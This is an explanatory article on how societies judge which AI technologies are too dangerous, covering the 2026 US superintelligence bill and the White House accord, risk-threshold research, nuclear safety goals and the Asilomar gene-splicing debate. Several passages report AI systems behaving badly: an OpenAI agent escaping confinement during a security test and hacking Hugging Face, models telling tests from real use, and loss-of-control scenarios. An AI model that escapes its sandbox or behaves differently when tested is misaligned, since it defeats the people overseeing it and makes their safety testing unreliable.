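# How societies try to agree on which AI technologies are too dangerous to build or release without control

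## What there is to agree on

Societies let people build most technologies freely, allow some only under supervision and forbid a few. Since the early 2020s, governments, companies, scientists and campaigners have argued over which of these approaches to take with artificial intelligence. The argument centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on superintelligence, AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In September 2026, American politicians proposed both a permanent criminal ban on superintelligence and a one-page accord under which AI companies would police themselves. Public consensus on either proposal would mean broad agreement across the main groups of society, including political parties, which is more than a bare majority but less than unanimity.

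### Building a model and letting it out

A frontier model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple connected units. Its abilities depend on the strengths of those connections, called weights, which developers set through training instead of programming the abilities line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes this training. Developers first collect and clean an immense body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine it with narrower examples and reward the outputs they want. Finally, they combine the model with other software,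 such as a chat window, web access or a filter against harmful requests, to make an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. An AI agent is a system with tools and memory that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight.

Deployment follows development and starts when somebody puts the system to use. The first user is often the developer, since companies run models internally as well as selling them. Outsiders use a closed-weight model by sending requests to the company's service, so the company can monitor them and cut them off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, after which the developer cannot recall it and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

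A government can intervene when a model is built or when it is released, and each option has drawbacks. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars and takes a great many chips, so few organisations can do it, and governments can regulate them through rules on chips or data. But nobody knows for certain what a model will be able to do before it exists, because new abilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Rules on chips are also becoming less effective, because developers can now train a cheap "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, or spread a training run over several sites.

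Waiting until deployment lets inspectors test a finished model, but they may still miss something. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, and test results do not reliably predict behaviour outside the test. Harm can also occur before deployment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped from confinement during a security test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). A rule that took effect only when a product went on sale would not have applied to that incident. Developers respond by combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, a strategy that an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

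### Three dangers

People who call AI dangerous usually have one of three things in mind. The most familiar is misuse, in which someone uses a model to write malicious code, run a fraud or plan an attack. The evidence is strongest for computer crime. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

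Loss of control refers to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This can happen without a malicious user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, concluded that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. The OpenAI escape fell far short of this definition, but it breached the barrier that developers rely on when they test such systems.

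Ordinary use can also cause harm, even when the product works more or less as sold. Models give false advice with confidence. Some users of companion chatbots grow lonelier, and early evidence suggests that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. The same experts found no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists much the same risks: loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

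Different dangers call for different remedies. Limiting who may use a model helps against misuse but does little against loss of control, which can begin inside the company that built the model. A ban on building models is poorly suited to problems such as bad advice or a shrinking job market. Two people who both tell a pollster that AI is dangerous may therefore want quite different laws.

### Four verdicts

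The strictest decision a society can make is that a system must never be built. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes a September 2026 bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, that would ban any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. A prohibition like this, which applies whatever the benefits, is called a red line.

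A moratorium forbids building only until a date passes or a condition is met. The same bill contains one. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, distinguishes the bill's permanent ban on superintelligence from its temporary pause on advanced AI. The pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. A licensing scheme would then replace the pause, but no one would have to show that advanced AI is safe before the pause ended.

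Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends licensing and testing. Developers of the largest models would have to test them, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluators, and the government could block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compared this plan with one that OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot stop a deployment. Without the power to block a release, testing informs the public but does not amount to licensing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argued against going further, calling a halt infeasible and undesirable on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that careful developers can make it safe. Those who want a ban reject the last of these reasons, and the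 other two are much weaker without it.

The least restrictive option is to leave the decision to the companies and their customers. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but leaves enforcement to the signatories. Trump had explained his preference for light regulation in May, when he cancelled the signing of an earlier order on reviewing new models. He said the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported.

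People also have to agree on what any of these verdicts covers, and the terms can mislead. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than outperforming humans at nearly all of them. Their bill also forbids systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research. Del Schlangen pointed out in the libertarian magazine Reason (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026) that the sponsors credit today's models with that capacity in their own press release. On Schlangen's reading, the bill would outlaw products that frontier companies already run, and it would apply even to people who only possess or fund them. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.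 Voters who support a ban on superintelligence may therefore have a hypothetical machine in mind, while officials may take the same word to include chatbots.

### One system under all four

Biology is a good test case because its useful and dangerous abilities are hard to separate. Researchers have used AI models to design viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli*, and such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, according to *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, an article from Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. But Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI and biosecurity* that a model able to design a harmless virus for delivering gene therapy could also design a more dangerous one. How much this adds to the threat is uncertain. In 2025 several developers put extra safeguards on new general-purpose models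 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Experts still find it difficult to say how much the need for materials holds an attacker back.

A flat prohibition on training models that can design viruses that infect people would remove the danger from law-abiding laboratories, but it would also block some medical uses, since gene-therapy viruses have to enter human cells too. A narrower prohibition could allow a model as long as it lacked that ability. The developers of Evo 2, one of the models behind the *E. coli* experiment, voluntarily did something similar when they left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data.

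A moratorium would let the laboratory proceed once some protection was in place. For example, the condition might be that every firm selling made-to-order DNA checks its orders for dangerous sequences, since a design is only text until someone manufactures the DNA. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that such screening is not yet mandatory across the whole private market in the United States. Someone would have to declare the condition met, and if nobody worked towards it, the moratorium would in effect become a ban.

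Under a licensing system, the laboratory could build the model but would then face an examiner, who might refuse release or allow only managed access, in which biologists use the model through a website without receiving its weights. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, observed that limited access may prevent some misuse but can also make it harder for outsiders to see what the models can do. Deciding which models to cover is also difficult. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only very large models from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, so they would not apply to a specialised model from a university.

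Under a market approach, each laboratory decides for itself what to build and release, which is close to the present American position. Voluntary restraint has a better record than its critics sometimes acknowledge, including the Evo 2 omission and many of the safeguards of 2025. But one laboratory's restraint does not bind another, and a single open release by a careless developer would be permanent.

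### Who has to agree

A person could accept every fact in that example and still choose any of the four verdicts. This is one reason why expert agreement settles less than people hope. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and is about as close to expert agreement as the field has come. Its contributors share an account of the evidence, which they wrote to help governments make their own choices.

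A poll majority means that more than half of a sample gave the same answer to one question, in one wording, at one time. The respondents may care little about the issue. Researchers use "salience" to mean how important people consider an issue relative to others. A ban that most voters favour but few rank highly puts little pressure on a legislature.

Cross-party consensus exists when rival parties want the same rule, but it does not always produce a law. In February 2026 the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced a biosecurity bill together, but their joint sponsorship did not make it law. Casar has spoken of a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, in the hope that some Republicans would join. Support from many legislators does not guarantee a law either. More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to back a superintelligence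 ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

Legal agreement can exist without the other kinds. President Biden imposed safety duties on AI developers in 2023 by executive order, which needs only the president's signature. Trump revoked the order, and AGORA, a database of AI rules, now lists it as defunct (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). Seventeen months after revoking it, Trump signed an order that partly revived government review of new models but made it voluntary. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that the review period had shrunk from 90 days in the draft to 30 after industry objected. The White House accord fits none of these categories because it is an agreement among companies about their own conduct.

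### Why ask the public at all

The most practical argument for seeking public agreement comes from that sequence of orders: rules that depend on one party's signature tend to last only while that party holds power. Another argument is about consent. Basu noted that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can read that warning and decide not to invest, but people who never buy a share or open a chatbot bear the same risk and have no comparable way to decline it.

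A sensible rule can still lack legitimacy if the wrong people set it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to Amodei's role in setting the pace because his company, Anthropic, was winning the race it proposed to slow.

Sceptics doubt that the public can decide which AI technologies are too dangerous, because most people cannot judge whether a model would help to make a virus. That is a fair objection to letting the public estimate the size of a risk. It is a weaker objection to letting them decide how much risk is worth accepting, since a virologist has no special authority on that question. Developers also cause some of the public's ignorance by keeping to themselves much of what they know about training, safeguards and internal use, which often leaves legislators and independent researchers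 uninformed as well.

The harder objection is that lawmakers may act too slowly. In the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei compared them to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello, and warned that AI could change beyond recognition in the years Congress may take to act. Progress has since sped up. Reason cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed.

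The remaining doubt is about manipulation, because companies and politicians try to shape what people believe about AI to protect their profits or win elections, and AI can itself be used to persuade people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that real-world use of AI for manipulation was documented but not yet widespread, and that it might grow as the models improve.

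## How regulators and researchers decide how much risk is acceptable

Long before anyone worried about AI, engineers had to decide how often they would let a dam, an aircraft or a reactor fail. They could not choose "never", because every safety measure uses resources and none is perfect. They usually adopt a risk threshold, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be before an activity counts as unacceptable. To choose this threshold, researchers since the late 1960s have mainly studied the risks people already run and what people say when asked which risks are acceptable.

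### Reading consent from behaviour

The modern debate began in 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that society had already found, through trial, error and correction, acceptable balances between the benefits of technologies and the deaths they cause. If that is right, analysts can work out the acceptable level of risk from accident records and economic statistics, without asking the public. This method is called revealed preference.

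Starr compared the accident rates of miners with their wages. For a handful of other activities, he estimated the risk of death and the yearly benefit in dollars per person. He plotted voluntary activities, such as skiing, separately from those he classed as involuntary, such as living with electric power. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also found that acceptable risk rose with about the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as valuable could be eight times as dangerous. People seemed to judge other risks against the ordinary risk of dying from disease.

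Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated the analysis on Starr's data and got different curves. They subtracted $2.00 an hour from miners' wages, their estimate of what the work would pay without the danger. The cubic relationship then disappeared, and the extra pay for danger rose roughly linearly with the risk. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit among voluntary activities and with about the sixth power among involuntary ones. Curves with such different exponents must cross, so the gap between them cannot be a constant factor of 1,000.

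Starr's curve for involuntary risks was based on four points. He placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily, because it had no benefit attached to it. For another, electricity, he estimated a benefit of about $1,000 per person a year from how far national output would fall without it. Otway and Cohen showed that a valuation based on the industry's own output gives about $100. They objected that other people had begun to quote Starr's numbers as if they were laws of behaviour. They noted that Starr himself had hedged his findings properly, and they did not dispute that personal control affects what risks people will accept.

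People also take risks for many reasons, a difficulty that better data would not have removed. Starr observed that more people travelled by car as driving became safer, and he took the level at which the risk settled as society's true judgment of what was acceptable. But disposable incomes roughly quadrupled while car travel grew about sevenfold, so perhaps people drove more because more of them could afford a car. Past choices also reflect what people knew at the time, so a smoker in 1940 who had never heard of the link with lung cancer did not consent to that risk.

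The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made a related objection in a Washington Post column in 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used this as a standard for nuclear plants. Lederberg calculated that this standard would allow a reactor to have a catastrophe causing ten fatal cancers every two and a half years. He argued that what a household pays for safe wiring and good appliances reveals something about how it values safety, but people can't buy reactor safety individually, and he was not sure they could escape the risk even by emigrating. He wanted the law to shift the risk of untried technologies from consumers to the firms that sponsor and profit from them.

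### Asking people instead

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead gave people a questionnaire, a method known as expressed preference. Their 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, a fairly liberal and environmentally minded group. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey almost word for word and described how it works in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). Some participants rank 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, by the risk of dying from them. They give the least risky a 10 and score the others in proportion, so that 20 means twice as risky. Other participants do the same for benefits.

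All participants then judge whether each risk is acceptable as it stands and, if not, how many times safer or riskier it should be. The acceptable level is the perceived risk divided by that factor. In the repeat survey, for example, motor vehicles had a risk score of 50 and the same participants wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

The 1978 answers counted against Starr's premise that society had already found the right balance. If it had, most people should have been content with the risks around them, but half of all the judgments were that a risk was too high and only a tenth were that it could be higher. The answers fit Starr's view of benefits better, since participants tolerated somewhat more risk from activities they thought useful, though the correlation was modest (0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other).

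Participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales, including how voluntary the risk is, how new it is and how well scientists understand it. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so a statistical technique called factor analysis could reduce the nine scales to two dimensions. The first, dread risk, is high for hazards that could kill many people at once, are usually fatal and provoke gut-level fear. The second, unknown risk, is high for hazards that are new, poorly understood and slow to show their effects. In the repeat survey, nuclear power had the highest dread rating of the 30 items, at 5.28 out of 7, and bicycles had the lowest, at 1.61.

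In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report that dread mattered most in laypeople's judgments of risk. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier laypeople thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Experts' risk ratings mostly followed the number of deaths in an average year. Ignorance of those numbers does not fully explain the difference, because laypeople could estimate them fairly well when asked, but their idea of risk included more than deaths.

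It is less certain how far this carries over to decisions. Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their version online in August 2013 with 75 usable participants, and the ranking of the 30 risks had barely changed in 35 years. But in 1978, the riskier people thought something was, the more they wanted its risk cut, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75, and by 2013 these had dropped to 0.19 and 0.25, too low to distinguish from chance with 30 items. The 2013 participants rated handguns the riskiest item but on average wanted almost no change in that risk, though the average may hide opposing preferences. They also did not accept more risk from activities they valued more.

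The participants in 2013 also agreed more about which things were dangerous than about how much safer they should be. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), they reached 0.37 on danger and between 0.21 and 0.28 on how much safer things should be. This is weak evidence, because the sample was only 75 people, half of them Democrats. The 1978 group reached 0.50 on both questions, but it was even less varied, and some of its agreement probably came from asking people who were alike. People in a society may therefore agree more easily on what is dangerous than on what to do about it.

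### Limits, bands and curves

Regulators cannot run a survey for every component, so they set limits in advance. The best-known limit comes from aviation. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American rule that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. If airliners fly 100 million hours a year, a failure at exactly that limit would happen about once a decade.

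Engineers reached this number by working backwards from the accident record. Serious accidents were happening about once in a million flight-hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's own systems, so these faults caused about one accident in ten million flight-hours. The engineers then assumed, for convenience, that an aircraft had about 100 possible system faults that could destroy it, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each fault one in a billion. This method draws heavily on Starr's approach, and nobody asked passengers what risk they would accept.

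British nuclear regulators use two limits. They consider a plant's risk to any one member of the public unacceptable if the chance of death is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million a year. Between these limits, they tolerate the risk only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent.

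Someone must therefore assign a monetary value to harm. In 1980 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the American nuclear regulator, proposed a similar test with a limit of $5 million for each early death averted. Suppose a backup pump costs $400,000 and would prevent an expected 0.001 early deaths a year over 40 years. The pump would avert 0.04 deaths at $10 million per death, so the operator could leave it out. At half the price, it would just meet the test. The British wording is more demanding, since an operator cannot reject a safety measure just because it costs more than the benefit is worth. The bands avoid a single cutoff between safe and unsafe, but the highest risk in the middle band is 100 times the lowest, and a plant's obligations within that band depend heavily on the monetary value assigned to a life and on who estimates the risk.

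Limits on individual risk also do not account for how many people die at once. If a million people each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million, the result could be one death every year or a million deaths once in a million years, and the average is the same. To distinguish these cases, engineers draw a graph with the number of deaths on one axis and the yearly frequency of accidents at least that deadly on the other. A plant passes if its curve stays below a limit line drawn on the graph. F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early version in 1967, with the amount of radioactive iodine released in place of the number of deaths.

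The slope of the line determines how much rarer a deadlier accident must be. Since both axes are normally logarithmic, a slope of minus one means that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A steeper line reflects a stronger aversion to large accidents and requires them to be rarer still. The advisory committee built the same preference into its own proposal by raising the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 100 people killed together counted as about 251. Slovic and colleagues pointed out that safety budgets are limited, so money spent on preventing one large accident is not available for preventing many small ones that may kill more people in total.

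Slovic and colleagues also doubted that any formula based on deaths could measure an accident's effect on society. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, yet it badly damaged the American nuclear industry. The researchers suggested that people saw the accident as a warning of further trouble from a technology they did not understand.

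Choosing where to put the line is a separate decision from choosing its slope. In the early 1980s, two engineers at the company General Atomic proposed two alternative policies for reactor accidents that happen once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. One policy allowed such an accident to cause up to 100 eventual cancer deaths, a thousand times the other's limit of 0.1.

### The American nuclear goal, worked through

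Since 1954, American law has required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear plants without defining it. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out to define the level of safety it was aiming for. It held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and adopted a final policy in 1986. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) describes this history.

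The policy's general goal is that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to individuals' life and health. It then sets a numerical objective that, for an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from all other accidents to which Americans are generally exposed.

To turn this into a yearly probability, one needs the background risk. Accidents killed about 95,000 of some 240 million Americans in 1986, or roughly 4 in 10,000, and regulators have conventionally used a rounded figure of 5 in 10,000. As a decimal that is 0.0005, and 0.1% is 0.001, so the calculation is:

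0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005

The limit is therefore 1 in 2 million a year. If 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant that only just meets it, reactor accidents would promptly kill one of them every 2,000 years on average. A parallel objective for cancer covers people within ten miles. The background cancer risk is about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the same 0.1% gives a limit of 1 in 500,000 a year.

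Engineers cannot observe a probability this small, so they break it into parts that they can study. The 1983 version of the policy also limited the chance of a reactor's core melting to 1 in 10,000 a year. If a core did melt that often, each meltdown could have no more than a 1 in 200 chance of promptly killing a given neighbour, because 0.0000005 divided by 0.0001 is 0.005. The containment building, remote site and evacuation plan have to keep the chance that low.

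This arithmetic does not explain why the share should be 0.1% rather than 1%. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, had suggested a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the total risk of death for the most exposed neighbour. Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, about the level of the routine risks people normally accept, and a much lower target for designers. The advisory committee described the choice of criteria as mainly a social and political task. The commission justified 0.1% by saying it was low enough for people living near a plant to have no special concern about it. Research on dread gives grounds to doubt this psychological claim, since people's concern about reactors does not depend on probability alone.

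The goal also has limited legal force, despite its precision. It does not replace the NRC's detailed regulations, and the commission did not want to license plants on the basis of the goal alone. The 1983 version left out sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because the commission had no basis for measuring those risks. Anyone who wants a similar number for AI will have the same problem measuring the risk of deliberate misuse.

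### Whether fear should count

A limit a thousand times below the ordinary risk of accidents is hard to justify by counting deaths alone. The NRC's advisers acknowledged that society might be willing to spend more on reactor safety than on many other kinds of safety. Scholars have argued ever since whether a government should follow that preference or correct it.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, fix on the worst outcome and forget how unlikely it is, and pick up fears from one another. A government that simply follows public alarm will then spend heavily on small risks and neglect large ones. As a check on fear, Sunstein would have expert agencies compare the costs and benefits of each rule. *Risk Within Reason* (1990), by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, had similarly argued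 that society puts too much weight on unlikely but conspicuous dangers, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about cars and diet. It included frontier technologies among the risks that get too much weight, because their size is hard to estimate.

Cost-benefit analysis requires a price for risk, which agencies derive from wages, according to The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life*. American workers who face an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident each year earn about $61 more on average. Multiplying $61 by 100,000 gives $6.1 million for each death avoided. Agencies use such figures to decide whether measures such as removing arsenic from drinking water are worth the expense. At that price, the maximum accident risk that the NRC's objective allows for someone living near a nuclear plant is worth about $3 a year.

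The $3 figure is roughly meant to show that the risk is too small to worry most people. But it comes from the extra pay that workers accepted for dangerous jobs, while a reactor's neighbour may have neither agreed to the risk nor been paid for it. Applying the workers' price to the neighbour repeats the inference that Lederberg objected to in Starr's work.

Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied to Sunstein in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006, arguing that people's beliefs about danger follow their ideas of a good society. People who value equality and distrust commerce tend to see industrial hazards as serious, while those who value individual enterprise tend to play them down. In the American argument over guns, one side fears being shot and the other fears being unable to defend itself. If they are right, an agency that dismisses one of these fears as a mistake is taking sides in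 a dispute about how to live, and voters have little say in its decision. Sunstein replied that governments should not base rules on factual errors, even when those errors come from people's values.

The survey evidence partly supports each side. Laypeople are not making an error that an expert could correct when they know roughly how many deaths a hazard causes but still rate it as worse because it could kill thousands at once or because nobody can escape it. Other fears are less well founded. For example, Slovic and colleagues reported a suggestion by the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky that some hostility to nuclear power comes from its resemblance to nuclear war. If Kahan and Slovic are right about culture, better information may do little to bring opposing groups together.

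One way to tell the two kinds of fear apart is to see whether a person still objects after learning the facts. A man who opposes a reactor because he thinks it could explode like an atomic bomb is wrong about physics and may change his mind when he learns this. His neighbour may accept that the risk is 1 in 2 million and still oppose the plant because the town never agreed to it, an objection that no risk estimate can refute.

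## How earlier technologies were judged: gene splicing, gene editing and modified crops

When people object to a technology for reasons that estimating its risks can't resolve, somebody still has to decide whether to allow it. Biologists and governments have faced this decision several times since the 1970s, using procedures that ranged from a closed meeting of experts to a nationwide debate. Some of their rules lasted for decades, while one failed within three years.

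### Gene splicing and the scientists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the product recombinant DNA and usually put it into the bacterium *E. coli* to multiply it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning an experiment with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned to object. Pollack worried that *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, might carry the virus's genes into people. Berg consulted colleagues and gave up that part of the work.

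Two years later, scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. The academy turned to Berg, who called six colleagues together for a day in April 1974. Their conclusions appeared in *Science* that July as a letter with eleven signatures, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). The signatories asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The pause was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. The signatories admitted that they were acting on a possible risk, with almost no data, and that their request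 would delay some worthwhile research.

The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the guests, about 90 American scientists and 60 from twelve other countries. Sixteen journalists came too, on condition that they published nothing until the meeting was over.

The participants tried to match the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk, rather than rule on the technology as a whole. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the scale they used. At the minimal level, scientists had to wear laboratory coats, disinfect contaminated materials and keep food out of the room. Low-risk work needed restricted access and safety cabinets for anything that might throw droplets into the air, and researchers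 could no longer suck liquid into a pipette by mouth. Moderate-risk work needed gloves and a laboratory with lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air would flow in. At the high level, workers passed through air locks, changed their clothes and showered on the way out.

Each kind of experiment then got a place on the scale. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed only the minimal level. Random fragments of mammal DNA might contain hidden viruses, so work with them required a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria too weak to survive outside it. Similar fragments of frog DNA needed only a low-risk laboratory if the scientists used the safest bacteria available. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes or growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that make something harmful.

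These placements were guesses, and the statement described the first estimates of risk as "difficult and intuitive". On the last morning, Berg called for a show of hands while people were still arguing about the wording. Fredrickson says four or five people voted against. They included James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Joshua Lederberg, the critic of Starr's reactor standard, who feared that guidelines would become legislation. The evening before, a panel of lawyers had described what courts and regulators might do if scientists failed to control themselves. Fredrickson thinks this made the others more determined to unite.

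The day after the Asilomar meeting ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for the laboratories it funded. Formal NIH guidelines followed in June 1976, and regulators did not relax them substantially until the end of 1978. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported that scientists had done millions of them without any documented harm to public health. Fredrickson argued against judging Asilomar by this record, because the participants could not have known it.

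### Who and what Asilomar left out

The scientists at Asilomar settled a public question almost entirely among themselves. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, later said that most participants read the letter and threw it away (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). No one from the group attended. Jonathan King, a member, said that sending a single left-winger to a conference of 150 people would have been a set-up.

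The organisers also kept weapons off the agenda. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore called recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that. One working group drafted a call for a treaty against altering microbes for military use. Baltimore explained that the organisers left it out of the final statement because participants disagreed about whether such a ban would violate freedom of inquiry. The Soviet Union had started a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA before Asilomar, so Berg and Singer's claim that the moratorium was "universally observed" can only be true of open science.

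Berg and Singer replied to the critics that they had left out ethics and law on purpose, because the meeting was short, the applications that worried people were remote, and laboratory safety was urgent. That is a fair defence of postponing a debate about redesigning human beings, but it is less convincing about weapons, which were a safety matter and, as the Soviet programme shows, not remote. Still, a sentence about weapons in the Asilomar statement would probably have changed little. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, came into force a month after the meeting. Its members agreed in 1980 that it covered recombinant DNA, but the Soviet Union had joined the treaty and broke it anyway.

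Excluding the public had more visible consequences. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that this kind of self-regulation protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually causes distrust. Within sixteen months of Asilomar, the distrust had spread to the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### The Cambridge review board

Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments at P3, the second-strictest of the four NIH containment levels. It advertised a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified section without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected to the laboratory. In June 1976 a weekly paper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and a secretary showed it to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. Vellucci enjoyed fighting with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard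 for a car park.

Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Mayor Vellucci's lasting contribution was to turn a question of research policy into one of local public health. Vellucci asked whether such experiments would be safer in an isolated area than in one of the country's most densely populated cities, and what would go down the drains. Treating the issue as a health question gave the council legal power, because Massachusetts cities could forbid anything they judged a danger to health. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported at the time that, after two crowded hearings, the councillors voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two strictest levels. They later extended it.

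The council also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, a panel of residents. It resembled a modern mini-public, except that officials chose the members instead of drawing lots. The members included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician, and none had experience in biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local news outlet. The board worked like a jury, hearing scientists argue for and against the research and requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt that it was safe for the city. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25.

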